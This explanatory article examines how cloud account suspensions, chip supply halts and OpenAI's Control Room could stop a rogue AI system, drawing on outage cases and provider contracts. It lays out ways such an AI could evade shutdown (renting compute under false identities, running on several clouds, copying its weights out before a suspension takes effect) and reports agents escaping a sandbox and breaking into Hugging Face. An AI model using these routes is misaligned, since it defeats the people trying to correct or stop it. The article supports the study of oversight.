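# Cutting off cloud accounts and chip supplies to stop an AI system

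## What does a running AI system depend on?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems such as chatbots and coding agents run on computers that somebody owns, powers and repairs. The most capable systems need specialised chips that only a few manufacturers can make, and their developers often rent these chips from large cloud companies. This dependence may give outsiders some control over an AI system that its developers can no longer stop. A cloud company can suspend the accounts through which the system rents its machines. Manufacturers, or the governments that regulate them, can halt deliveries of new chips and spare parts, as well as repairs to existing chips.

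A rogue AI is an AI system that acts against its developers' wishes and that they cannot stop without outside help. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (2025) also includes pursuing its own goals in the definition, but those goals make little difference to how anyone would take away the system's chips.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines the broader condition, loss of control, as one or more AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) compared definitions and found that they differ on whether control can be regained at all. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its whole framework on the distinction between cases where it can and cases where it can't.

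### Weights, inference and accelerators

A trained AI model is a large file of numbers called weights, or parameters. The developer trains the model by repeatedly adjusting the weights using examples. Running the finished model is called inference. The computer converts the user's text into numbers, combines them with the weights in a long series of multiplications, and produces the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. It then repeats the process for each following token.

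Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough suitable chips can run the model, even without the developer's consent. Most developers of the strongest models keep the weights on machines they control and sell access over the internet. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download.

Ordinary processors do the arithmetic for large models too slowly to be useful, so these models run on accelerators, which are chips that do a great many multiplications at once. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), which were first designed for computer graphics, and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Compute means the capacity to run calculations, which for large models depends mostly on how many accelerators one can use.

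*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the standard reason for targeting chips even though the weights are what make the model, which is that compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable. Large clusters draw a lot of power, sellers can refuse to supply them, and operations can be counted. Weights have these properties to a lesser degree. A thief can copy the file without removing the original, whereas a chip can only be in one place at a time.

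### The firms behind a running model

The developer trains the model and, unless it publishes the weights, decides who may use the model. It can close a customer's access or shut down every copy on machines it controls. Once it publishes the weights, it permanently loses control over who uses the model, because nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded.

A cloud provider rents out computers in its data centres. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are the largest worldwide, while Oracle is an important supplier of big AI clusters and Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent are strong in China. A provider can refuse a customer or stop the machines the customer is using. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) lists disabling an AI system that behaves like a computer worm among a provider's possible tasks. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical,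 and Social Transformation* (2026) points out that control over cloud access can be a bottleneck separate from ownership of chips. Some developers, such as Google, are their own cloud provider, so the company that would have to cut off the AI is the one that built it.

The data-centre owner, often the cloud provider itself and sometimes a landlord, supplies the building, electricity and cooling. A landlord can cut the power, but that stops every tenant on the circuit, so it is less precise than suspending a cloud account.

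Data centres depend on chipmakers. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) names Nvidia as the leading designer of AI chips, followed by AMD and by Broadcom, which designs chips jointly with large data-centre operators such as Google. Designers decide who gets new accelerators and write much of the software that runs on them. Most rely on a foundry, a factory that manufactures to other firms' designs, to make the chips. For the most advanced chips, the foundry is nearly always Taiwan's TSMC, which also does most of the advanced packaging, the step that joins processor and memory into one part. If TSMC stopped taking orders, designers would have little to sell. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) finds no alternative for the packaging at comparable scale or yield, and judges that nobody could build a secret factory for frontier AI chips today, because such plants are too large and complex.

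An accelerator also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make it. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest circuits using extreme ultraviolet light. It can refuse to sell a new machine or to service one it has sold.

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measures market concentration at each link in the supply chain with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of firms' squared market shares, scaled so that a monopoly scores 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same concentration. Cloud infrastructure scores 1,410, or about seven equal firms. High-bandwidth memory scores 4,174 (2.4 firms), advanced packaging 8,100 (1.2 firms) and ASML's machines 10,000. One firm also sells about 86 percent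 of AI accelerators.

The three largest cloud providers' 63 percent market share is based on revenue, which Akimitsu labels a proxy for installed chips. It therefore doesn't measure their share of the world's accelerators, and it doesn't show how much compute is held by smaller providers or by companies that run their own chips.

The links with the fewest firms are the ones furthest from the running model. A refusal by ASML to supply its machines would be nearly impossible to get around, but it would not switch off any existing chips. A cloud provider can stop a machine that is running now, but a customer it turns away can try a competitor.

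Governments can restrict what all of these firms sell. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, and the restrictions also cover chipmaking equipment, including ASML's machines.

### How much hardware one copy needs

The minimum for one running copy follows from a division, because the weights have to fit in the accelerators' memory:

accelerators needed ≥ (number of parameters × bytes per parameter) ÷ memory per accelerator

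A model with one trillion parameters, each stored in one byte, takes up 1,000 gigabytes (GB). Holding it in memory requires 13 older accelerators with 80 GB each, such as Nvidia's H100. Nvidia lists 288 GB for its current Rubin GPU, now in full production, so four can hold the model. A single Rubin rack has 72 of these GPUs.

Real deployments use more. Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is a model of exactly this size. vLLM is a popular open-source program for running models, and its guide, *Kimi K2 Instruct*, gives 16 of the 80 GB chips as the smallest workable set. Kimi K2's successor, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion parameters but stores most of them in half a byte each, so the file is 1,561 GB. AMD (2026) and Hyperstack, a company that rents out GPUs, have each published a way to run it.

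| Model | Size of weights | Accelerator | Chips by division | Chips in the recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | about 1,000 GB | H800, 80 GB | 13 | 16 (vLLM) |
| Kimi K3 | 1,561 GB | H100, 80 GB | 20 | 32 (Hyperstack) |
| Kimi K3 | 1,561 GB | MI355X, 288 GB | 6 | 8 (AMD) |

Splitting Kimi K3 evenly over eight chips would put 195 GB on each, but AMD counts 205 GB because every chip keeps its own copy of certain parts. The model also has to store the conversation so far, which adds about 15 GB per chip for a single conversation of a million tokens. Together, the weights and conversation fill 71 percent of the memory, not counting communication buffers and other overhead, which AMD left out.

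Servers also tend to come with eight accelerators, so the number needed usually rises in steps of eight. According to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), Kimi K3 barely fits on one server with eight Nvidia B300 chips, while running it on the earlier B200 chips takes at least 16.

The largest deployments are large for a different reason, which is efficiency. Kimi K2 and K3 are mixture-of-experts models, which consist of many blocks, or experts, and use only a few for any one token (16 of 896 in K3). All the experts must stay in memory because the next token may use different ones, so the chips are used efficiently only when requests from many users arrive together. LMSYS's *Deploying Kimi K2 with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes spreading K2 over 128 GPUs for this reason, and Kargwal's *How to Use and Deploy Kimi K3* reports that Moonshot recommends 64 or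 more accelerators for K3.

A rogue AI with one copy to run and no paying customers could ignore that advice. Hyperstack's 32 older cards rent for $64 an hour, or roughly $46,000 for a thirty-day month, which many small businesses could pay. So one copy of a strong open-weight model needs only one or a few servers, which is very little to hide. Running a thousand copies at eight chips each would take 8,000 accelerators. For comparison, Heim and colleagues say the data centres that train and serve the most advanced models have tens of thousands of accelerators each.

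### Compute in use and future compute

A cloud suspension cuts off compute that is already in use. The provider stops the machines, along with whatever was running on them. The chips are undamaged, and the provider can rent them to somebody else the same day.

Accelerators already delivered keep working after a supply halt. The halt affects only how fast the total can grow and whether owners can replace chips that fail. An AI system that already has the eight accelerators it needs would keep running as before. One trying to expand from eight to 8,000 would have to get the rest from chips that other people already own.

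To suspend an AI system's cloud account, a provider must know which account it is. Halting chip deliveries works without anyone knowing where the AI is, but for that reason it affects every hospital, university and company waiting for chips.

### Three positions an AI's compute can be in

The effect of cutting off cloud accounts or chip supplies depends on who owns or rents the hardware. An AI system normally starts out on machines that its developer owns or rents under its own account. Suspending that account is easy, because the provider knows the customer and the customer wants the machines stopped.

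An AI agent, meaning a system that carries out tasks with software tools, can still depend on its developer's infrastructure even when it appears to have escaped. The program that steers an agent is small and can run on almost any computer, but if it calls the model over the internet, the model still runs in a data centre belonging to the developer or its cloud provider. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) calls this the inference chokepoint and argues that every reasoning step of a frontier-capable agent must pass through a small number of cloud providers. That seems right for models whose weights have stayed with their developers. The claim is much weaker for open-weight models, since eight accelerators can now run Kimi K3.

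In the second position, the AI uses compute under another name. It might rent machines with a false identity or a stolen account, have a person rent them on its behalf, or break into servers. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the result a shadow population, meaning copies that keep running without authorisation while the organisation believes it has shut them down. Renting takes money, and *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* argues that access to cryptocurrency should in itself count as a dangerous capability, because cryptocurrency is so easy to exchange for goods and services, including compute.

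A provider can suspend such an account as easily as any other once it has identified which customer is the AI. If the AI has broken into a company's own servers, there may be no cloud account to suspend, and the company has to remove the AI.

The third position is owning the chips. AI systems are not legal persons, so the buyer on paper would be a company or an individual acting for the AI, knowingly or not. If the buyer keeps the chips in its own building, there is no cloud provider to suspend access. A supply halt can still deny the owner more chips and, eventually, replacements, but only if sellers recognise the buyer or stop selling to everyone. Export rules already face this problem. Ansari notes that they assume someone can check who is using a chip after its sale and can spot shipments diverted through third countries. The rules themselves provide neither ability.

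## What happens when a cloud account is suspended?

Once a cloud provider knows which of its customers is the AI, it can stop that customer's machines by suspending or terminating the account. The provider can undo a suspension, whereas termination ends the contract and leads to the deletion of the customer's data. Both stop the machines and block the login right away. The provider keeps the customer's disks during a suspension but wipes them weeks or months after a termination. For an AI, those disks may hold a copy of its weights.

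### What the provider switches off

Cloud customers manage their rented machines through the control plane, the software that starts, stops, finds and connects the machines. A suspended customer can no longer use the control plane, and the provider shuts down whatever the customer had running.

Google groups each customer's machines, storage and settings into projects. According to Google Cloud's *project suspension guidelines*, suspending a project shuts down its workloads and locks out its users, and the owner gets an email explaining how to appeal. Google can also suspend a person's access to all of Google Cloud, but that person keeps other Google services such as Gmail. So an AI that had signed up with a Gmail address could still receive mail there, including the appeal instructions and the confirmation message for a new account at another provider.

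The effect of a suspension depends on what the provider suspends. If a customer has five projects and Google suspends one, the other four can keep running. Suspending the billing account, through which the customer pays, stops everything attached to it. Google Cloud also offers a milder form of suspension to resellers, the firms that sell its services to their own customers. It prevents a customer from creating new machines but leaves existing ones running. Applied to an AI, this would limit its growth without stopping it.

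When a machine shuts down, it loses its working memory, including the weights loaded into the accelerators and any task the AI had in progress. Files on disk survive, but the customer can't read them. If the provider lifts the suspension, the AI can reload its weights from disk and continue from any notes it saved. Google warns that customers may have to restart some services by hand.

The customer also loses network connections, since the addresses and routes that led to the machines belong to the provider. Domain names take longer to cut off. When an account closes, AWS (Amazon's cloud business) sends daily notices for five days before it suspends domain names registered through that account, and then starts to delete them. During those five days, the owner may be able to point the name at a server elsewhere.

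Large AI customers often reserve accelerators for months or years ahead. AWS can charge customers for the time their accounts are suspended, although its customer agreement also allows it to waive the bill. The University of Iowa, which manages AWS accounts for its staff, warns them that they lose the unused part of a reservation when AWS permanently deletes a closed account. A customer whose account is restored before then may still have to wait for chips if the provider has let someone else use them.

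### From suspension to deletion

Google marks a project for deletion after nine months of suspension and deletes it about 30 days later, though it deletes some resources, such as Cloud Storage files, much sooner. AWS is faster. According to an answer on its public help forum, *how to open my terminated aws account*, AWS closes a suspended account after 30 days and terminates it 90 days later, and it may delete resources at any point during the suspension. AWS confirms the 90 days on a support page and adds that it then deletes the account's content.

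| Stage | Google Cloud | AWS |
|---|---|---|
| Suspension that nobody resolves | Marked for deletion after nine months | Closed after 30 days; deletion possible at any time |
| Next stage | Deletion after about 30 days, some storage much sooner | Customer can still reopen the account for 90 days, then deletion |
| Longest total | About ten months | About four months |

AWS promises less in its contract than its help pages describe. It agrees to leave a customer's content in place for 30 days after termination, unless it terminates for cause or to comply with a law or a government request. Terminating an account used by an AI acting against its developer's wishes would very likely fall under one of those exceptions, so AWS would be free to delete everything immediately.

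Fast deletion may be undesirable because it would destroy the logs along with one copy of the weights. Those logs may be the best record of what the AI did and where it sent other copies. The customer can't read a suspended disk, so waiting adds little risk as long as the suspension holds. Investigators would therefore do better to have the provider suspend the account, preserve the disks, and terminate the account only once they know whether other copies exist. The main risk in waiting is that somebody lifts the suspension, by mistake or because of a convincing appeal.

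### Railway, May 2026

Railway hosts other people's software and has about 3 million users. It runs their programs on Google Cloud, AWS and its own hardware, Railway Metal. On 19 May 2026, Google mistakenly suspended Railway's main account without warning, as part of an automated action that affected many accounts. Railway describes the incident in *Incident Report* (Khanduri and De Arkland, 2026).

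| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 22:10 | Railway's monitoring detects failures |
| 22:19 | Staff find that Google has suspended the account |
| 22:22 | Railway files an urgent ticket and contacts its account manager at Google |
| 22:29 | Google restores access to the account, but machines stay off and disks stay unreadable |
| 22:35 | Programs on AWS and Railway Metal start to become unreachable |
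| 23:54 | All disks are ready again |
| 01:30 | Machines on Google Cloud start to recover |
| 01:38 | Network traffic flows again |
| 04:00 | Dashboard and logins work |
| 06:14 | Railway counts the outage as over |

The reported times are slightly inconsistent. Khanduri and De Arkland say Google suspended the account at 22:20, which is ten minutes after the first failures and one minute after staff had found the cause. They also give both 01:30 and 01:38 for the return of the network. Either way, the account was suspended for between nine and nineteen minutes, and Railway was down for about eight hours.

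Railway spent most of that time restarting. Regaining access to the account didn't bring back the disks, machines or network, which each had to be recovered separately. The network came back last, about three hours after access, and Railway was still waiting to hear whether the delay was on Google's side. Railway then held back its customers' queued updates so that they wouldn't all run at once and overload the system. This slow recovery helps someone trying to stop an AI, because even a brief suspension can knock out a complicated service for hours. It also prolongs the harm when the wrong customer is suspended. InfoQ's *Google Cloud Suspends Railway's Production Account, Causing Eight-Hour Platform-Wide Outage* notes that Railway's users couldn't even retrieve their own database backups during the outage, because the dashboard and the programming interface were both down.

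Google did not control the machines at AWS or in Railway's own racks, and those machines kept running. They became unreachable because of how Railway directed traffic. One of Railway's edge proxies receives each request and forwards it to the machine running the right program. The proxy finds that machine using a routing table, and the software that supplied the tables ran only on Google Cloud. The proxies kept temporary copies of the tables, or caches, so for a while nothing seemed wrong outside Google. When the copies expired, the proxies could no longer find programs that were still running normally.

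The caches began to expire at 22:35, fifteen minutes after the stated time of the suspension, although Khanduri and De Arkland write elsewhere that the network kept running for an hour. Both accounts may be right if the caches expired at different times.

Suspending an account at one provider took down Railway customers' services on three, because those services need to receive requests. The same suspension might not stop an AI agent, which mostly needs to send requests to websites, to its model and to other computers. An outgoing request doesn't depend on a proxy knowing where the sender is, and Railway's description of the fault covers only incoming traffic. An agent running on one of the AWS machines that night could probably have kept working while its owners saw error pages and thought it was off.

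Railway plans to spread its databases over AWS and its own hardware and keep Google Cloud only as a backup, so that losing any one provider would no longer take down the rest. An AI, or a person helping one, could build a system this way from the start.

### UniSuper, May 2024

Google accidentally deleted the private cloud on which UniSuper, an Australian pension fund, ran much of its business. A private cloud is a set of machines operated for one customer alone. Google staff had set it up in early 2023 with an internal tool and left one field blank. Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024) explains that the tool filled the blank with a fixed term of one year, and nobody noticed. When the year ended, Google's system deleted the private cloud automatically. UniSuper had no warning because Google sends deletion notices only when the customer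 has asked for the deletion.

UniSuper had kept a duplicate in case of an outage. During the incident, it said in a joint statement with Google that the deletion had happened "across both of these geographies". Google's later review instead described the loss of one private cloud in one region, spread over two zones (separate sites within a region), which would put the copies closer together than "geographies" suggests. In both accounts, the copies belonged to the same private cloud, and one deletion removed them both. A second copy at another site protects against a fire or a power cut, but not against a command that applies to the whole subscription.

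UniSuper's backups survived because they were stored outside the environment that was deleted. Some were in Google's ordinary storage service in the same region, and others were with a different provider. Restoring from them was still slow, because UniSuper had to recover hundreds of virtual machines along with their databases, applications and network settings. iTnews' *UniSuper's Google cloud deletion traced to "blank parameter" in setup* reports that its online services were inaccessible for nine days.

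An AI with a backup would have far less to rebuild. The weights of Kimi K3, the largest of the open-weight models described earlier, take up 1,561 GB. Over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, a common speed between data centres, the transfer would take:

1,561 GB × 8 bits per byte ÷ 10 gigabits per second ≈ 1,250 seconds, or about 21 minutes

At a tenth of that speed it would take three and a half hours. Even with the time needed to load the model and start the software, an AI that already had a suitable server could be running again the same day. Finding the server is the hard part. A deletion therefore does lasting damage only if it removes every copy of the weights, or if the AI can't get the hardware to run the remaining copies.

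### An AI service on two clouds

Suppose a company runs one copy of its model on cloud A and another on cloud B, with customer logins and routing on A, much as Railway had. The AI starts acting against the company's wishes, and the company doesn't trust its own controls to stop it.

| Part of the service | Only cloud A suspends | Both clouds suspend |
|---|---|---|
| Model on cloud A | Stops | Stops |
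| Model on cloud B | Keeps running | Stops |
| Customers' access | Fails, at the latest when caches expire | Fails |
| Weights stored on A and B | A's copy locked, B's usable | Both locked |
| Copies of the weights anywhere else | Untouched | Untouched |
| Passwords and keys for other services | Still valid | Still valid |
| Actions already taken | Not reversed | Not reversed |

If only A suspends the account, the main worry is the model on cloud B. It keeps its chips and internet connection, and there may no longer be customers to notice what it does. Whoever requests the suspension has to ask both providers, preferably at the same time, because an AI that sees its machines on A disappear may start copying itself out of B. Large developers may run their models in more than two places. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, relays a warning that big models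 run in data centres around the world, and that the developer may not control all of them.

Suspending both accounts stops every copy inside them but doesn't revoke the AI's credentials for other services. A password for an email service, a key for a code-hosting site or the key to a cryptocurrency wallet still works, and each service has to revoke its own. For example, the suspension of Railway's account didn't end the company's arrangements with GitHub, where many Railway customers keep their code. GitHub restricted some of Railway's traffic for a few hours, but only because the restart had caused a surge of requests.

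These leftovers matter only if a copy of the AI, or a person working with it, can still use them. If the only record of a password was on a suspended disk, the AI has lost it in practice. If an agent on a rented server elsewhere has the same password, the suspension doesn't affect that agent unless it was calling the model on A or B for its reasoning.

Suspending an account also doesn't reverse what the AI has already done elsewhere. In July 2026, several OpenAI models got around their controls during an internal security test and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Stopping the models afterwards couldn't undo the break-in. If the AI has made a payment, sent an email or installed a program on someone else's computer, dealing with the effects takes other people and much more time.

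### The developer's own switch

A developer that runs its own model may not need the cloud provider to stop it. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, a description of its precautions published in November 2026, OpenAI reported that it can stop the model output of a research job within 35 seconds of an order. It does this with a system called Control Room, which connects to every research job that runs a model, including training and testing, according to OpenAI's *Control Room*.

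A research job is a program that repeatedly requests text from an inference engine, the software that runs the model. *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report by 凤凰网, describes how such a job is stopped. Other models monitor the reasoning and actions of the model in training, and can alert staff or pause the job when they find a problem. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room. The next time the job requests text, the engine checks whether it still has permission and refuses the request.

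The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a cache, as Railway's did. The engine stores recent permissions for a short time instead of checking each time, so a cancelled job can keep running until the stored permission expires. OpenAI is working to eliminate the delay.

*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report from 日本時事新聞, points out that because the check is in the engine, it works even if the researcher who wrote the job forgot to include a way of stopping it. For its frontier research jobs, OpenAI also designed the system to fail closed. If Control Room breaks down, or if someone switches it off or tampers with it, the engines refuse all requests until it is back, so an AI that attacked Control Room to keep running would cut itself off.

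Control Room is more precise than a cloud suspension because it can stop one job among thousands without affecting anyone else's work. But it only stops the model from producing more output, while a suspension shuts down the machines. A script the model had already started could presumably keep running until someone stopped it too.

OpenAI built all this after a training run proved slow to stop without it. On 20 September 2026, an agent in training used a gap in the network filtering of its sandbox, the closed-off environment meant to contain it, to send questions to an outside chatbot. Stan reports that an alert went off about 12 minutes after the first question got through, and that a member of staff acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should then have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff took roughly two and a half hours from the alert to end it manually. OpenAI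 paused the training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October and added blocks in two independent layers.

A quicker switch would have removed only part of that delay. A month earlier, OpenAI had said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that teams should pause an activity if they couldn't clear a warning within 30 minutes. The September run continued for five times that long after its alert. If Control Room had been working and staff had taken the full 30 minutes, the agent would have been online for about 43 minutes: 12 minutes before the alert, 30 minutes to decide and 35 seconds to stop. Nearly all of that time would have been spent noticing the problem and deciding what to do. A cloud provider would probably need longer for both, since it has to learn from someone else that the customer's AI is misbehaving and then check that the request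 is genuine.

Control Room also works only on the engines that OpenAI has connected to it. OpenAI's customer-facing services run on a separate, more centralised system with its own procedures for taking a model offline. If someone stole the weights and ran them on a rented server with ordinary software such as vLLM, that software would not need Control Room's permission to run. OpenAI could then only tell the company renting out the server and hope that it suspended the account.

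## When do cloud providers cut customers off?

A cloud provider that learns a customer's AI is out of control needs legal grounds to switch off the customer's machines. Its standard customer agreement will usually provide them, because providers write these agreements and keep wide discretion. Large AI developers probably negotiate their own contracts, which are mostly secret and may protect them better.

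### What the agreements allow

AWS can suspend a customer "immediately upon notice" if it reasonably determines that the customer's use of its services poses a security risk to AWS or any third party, or could harm other customers' systems, create legal liability or be fraudulent.

Google Cloud's terms of April 2026 are more lenient on paper. If a customer breaks the acceptable use policy, which lists forbidden uses, Google asks for a correction and can suspend them after 24 hours. It can suspend immediately to protect its own services or its other customers, to comply with the law, or if it suspects an outsider has got into the account. But a separate clause also forbids any use that breaks the policy, and Google can suspend immediately for a breach of that clause, so the 24-hour wait is a weak limit.

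Microsoft agrees in its standard subscription agreement to suspend only "the minimum necessary part" of a customer's services. It gives notice first, unless it reasonably believes it has to act immediately. Its acceptable use policy, in *For Online Services*, forbids any attempt to break into or disrupt computer systems, accounts or networks.

| | AWS | Google Cloud | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
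| Immediate suspension | Security risk to anyone, possible liability or fraud, material breach | Threat to Google or its customers, suspected intrusion, legal duty, breach of usage restrictions | When Microsoft reasonably believes it can't wait |
| Notice in other cases | None beyond the notice of suspension | 24 hours to correct a policy violation | Advance notice of unstated length; 30 days for unpaid bills |
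| Termination if the customer doesn't fix the problem | After 30 days of suspension | 30 days after written notice of a material breach | After 60 days of suspension |

AWS can cut a customer off immediately if the problem can't be fixed. Google gained a similar right in September 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' terms.

### Would a rogue AI meet the grounds?

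None of the suspension clauses mentions an AI acting against its developer's wishes, so the provider has to base a suspension on what the AI does. If the AI breaks into other people's computers, all three companies can suspend the account. The developer can't avoid this by saying it didn't want the break-in. AWS holds customers responsible for everything that happens under their accounts, "regardless of whether the activities are authorized by you".

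If the AI has taken over its developer's account, the developer will normally ask the provider to suspend the account. Google and Microsoft also list unauthorised access as a ground for suspension. It isn't clear whether a customer's own software counts as an unauthorised outsider, but a provider is unlikely to dispute this when the customer wants the machines stopped.

The hardest case for the provider is an AI that rents accelerators, pays its bills and does no visible harm. AWS requires every customer to confirm that it can lawfully enter into contracts, and gives minors as an example of those who can't. An AI can't truthfully confirm this, so AWS could probably treat an account the AI opened itself as fraudulent. But if a person opened the account on the AI's behalf, the confirmation would be true. AWS and Google could still end the contract without giving a reason, but only with 30 days'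 notice, which would give the AI a month to find somewhere else to run.

AWS can cut off a customer immediately to comply with "requests of governmental entities", so an official may not need a court order. Google's equivalent clause is narrower, because Google must reasonably believe that continuing the service would break the law.

The provider also has to find out about the problem. AWS agrees not to look at customers' content except to run its services or comply with the law. Google uses automated tools to detect abuse of its own generative AI services, but a customer running its own model on rented machines doesn't use those services. Unless the AI causes trouble on the provider's network, the first warning will probably come from the developer, a victim, a government or a journalist.

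### Four deliberate cut-offs

Providers have used these powers against a social network, an oil refiner, a military intelligence unit and the companies of a whole country. None of these customers was an AI developer, but the cases show how long providers take to act on different kinds of evidence and how much warning customers get.

| Customer | Trigger | Time from trigger to cut-off | Notice | Outcome |
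|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parler, January 2021 | Riot at the US Capitol | 4 days | About a day | Court refused to restore service |
| Nayara Energy, July 2025 | EU sanctions | 4 or 10 days | "Abrupt", according to Nayara | Microsoft restored service within days |
| Israel's Unit 8200, September 2025 | Newspaper investigation | About 7 weeks | A few days at most | Selected services disabled, data already moved |
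| Russian companies, 2024 | EU sanctions | About 7 months | Months | Shutdown in stages |

Parler, a social network popular with American conservatives, ran on AWS. *Parler LLC v. Amazon Web Services, Inc*, a court order published by FindLaw, describes how AWS cut it off. AWS said it had complained to Parler for weeks about posts that encouraged violence. On 6 January 2021, supporters of President Trump stormed the Capitol. Three days later, AWS emailed Parler that it would suspend the account just before midnight on 10 January, and Parler went offline that night. By then, Parler had a backlog of 26,000 posts that it admitted potentially encouraged violence.

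Parler sued the next morning, arguing that AWS owed it 30 days to fix any breach. The judge disagreed because the contract also allowed AWS to suspend or terminate immediately when a customer was in breach, and Parler didn't deny that some posts had broken the rules. Techdirt's *Judge Easily Rejects Parler's Demands To Have Amazon Reinstate Parler* reports that at least six other large providers refused to host Parler.

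AWS's current agreement is slightly more favorable to a customer in Parler's position. AWS can still suspend an account immediately, but it can terminate one immediately only if the problem has no remedy or has lasted through 30 days of suspension. The change makes little difference for stopping an AI, since a suspension already shuts the machines down.

Microsoft's suspension of Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner about half owned by Russia's Rosneft, was just as quick but didn't last. The EU sanctioned Nayara on 18 July 2025. According to Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025), employees lost access to their email and company data, and Nayara asked a court in New Delhi to order Microsoft to restore it. On 30 July, Nayara's lawyer told the judge that Microsoft had done so.

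Reports differ on how long the outage lasted. The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara, Lawsuit Disposed Of* dates the suspension to the Monday two days before the hearing. Reuters' sources, quoted in Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff*, put it on the Tuesday of the previous week.

Microsoft reversed its decision after the customer went to court in a country that didn't share the EU's position. The sanctions were still in force, and Microsoft said it was still discussing the matter with the EU. The operator of a rogue AI could also go to court, and might succeed if its government didn't believe the accusation or valued the company.

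The Guardian reported on 6 August 2025 that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, used Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft opened a review nine days later. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had not looked at the customer's content. It had examined its own financial statements, internal documents and messages, and found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's account, including the Israeli defense ministry's use of Dutch storage and AI services. Microsoft then disabled specific subscriptions and continued its other work for Israel. Smith acknowledged that the Guardian's sources had information Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments.

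The review took too long to stop the data from being moved. According to a Guardian report, reprinted in the Irish Examiner as *Microsoft blocks Israel's use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, the unit appears to have moved as much as 8,000 terabytes out of the Netherlands within days of the first article. That would take about 74 days at 10 gigabits per second, so the unit must have had much faster links. The weights of Kimi K3 are about 5,000 times smaller. If Google gave an AI 24 hours to correct a violation, the AI could copy those weights out nearly seventy times at 10 gigabits per second. A provider that wants to contain an AI therefore has to stop the machines before it explains why.

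Lawfare, a website on national security law, treats the Unit 8200 case as evidence that private companies as well as governments can operate "kill switches". The case is also the closest to what a provider would face if outsiders accused a customer's AI of going rogue, because the proof was inside the customer's account, where Microsoft had agreed not to look. Providers hardly needed to investigate in the Parler and EU sanctions cases, since Parler's posts were public and anyone could look up the sanctions list.

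Microsoft's withdrawal from Russia was the slowest. It stopped new sales soon after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 but kept serving existing customers. AWS had less to withdraw. According to S&P Global, Amazon said in March 2022 that AWS had no data centres or offices in Russia, and wrote in a blog post that its largest customers there were companies headquartered abroad.

In December 2023 the EU banned the supply of business software to Russian companies from 20 March 2024. Microsoft warned customers that they would lose the products and "any data stored in them", according to a letter quoted in Data Center Dynamics' *Microsoft suspends access to cloud services for Russian companies*. Amazon sent a similar letter, The Record reported in *Russians will no longer be able to access Microsoft cloud services*. Microsoft then reportedly postponed the cutoff. The shutdowns began in July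 2024, according to The Moscow Times' *Microsoft Blocks Russian Corporate Clients From Cloud Services, Vendor Says* (2024). Such a long wait makes sense for ending a trade without chaos, but it would have given an AI months to leave.

### Providers' stakes in AI developers

None of these four customers can have mattered much to its provider's profits. The leading AI developers do matter to their providers' profits, and some providers also own part of them.

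After OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Microsoft held roughly 27 percent of the company, a stake it valued at about $135 billion. OpenAI had also agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. About a week later, OpenAI signed a seven-year, $38 billion contract with AWS. Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic, the developer of Claude, by the end of 2024. According to court filings reported in early 2025, Google owned 14 percent of Anthropic, without voting rights. These sums have probably grown since.

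In a short suspension, a cloud provider's rental income matters less than its ownership stake in the customer. The AWS contract averages about $15 million a day, so shutting off everything it covers for a day would cost AWS at most that much, and AWS's standard terms would let it bill for the time anyway. A 10 percent fall in OpenAI's value would have cost Microsoft $13.5 billion on paper, and a public suspension over an out-of-control AI could easily cause such a fall.

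Providers have overlooked a good customer's violations. *Court Rejects Parler's Demand That Amazon Host Its Services*, on Eric Goldman's blog, describes how AT&T once signed a contract that let a spammer ignore AT&T's rules. AT&T took the spammer offline only when the contract became public. The post, by two internet lawyers, also argues that current events and public relations influenced AWS's decision to stop hosting Parler. They say platforms readily remove content they find inflammatory but resist when an outsider tries to make them remove it.

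Reputation can also push a provider to act faster. Goldman lists the risks AWS would have run by keeping Parler, including criminal liability and attacks from politicians and the public. When Amazon defended the suspension in court, it also cited Parler users' threats against its delivery drivers and other staff (Rosenblatt and Dolmetsch, 2021, *Amazon's other reason for booting Parler*).

Providers have the strongest reason to act quickly when an AI threatens their own systems. If it attacked the control plane or other customers' machines, the provider would lose far more by waiting than it earned from one account. An automated action by Google mistakenly suspended Railway, which suggests that for some kinds of violation nobody considers the customer's value first.

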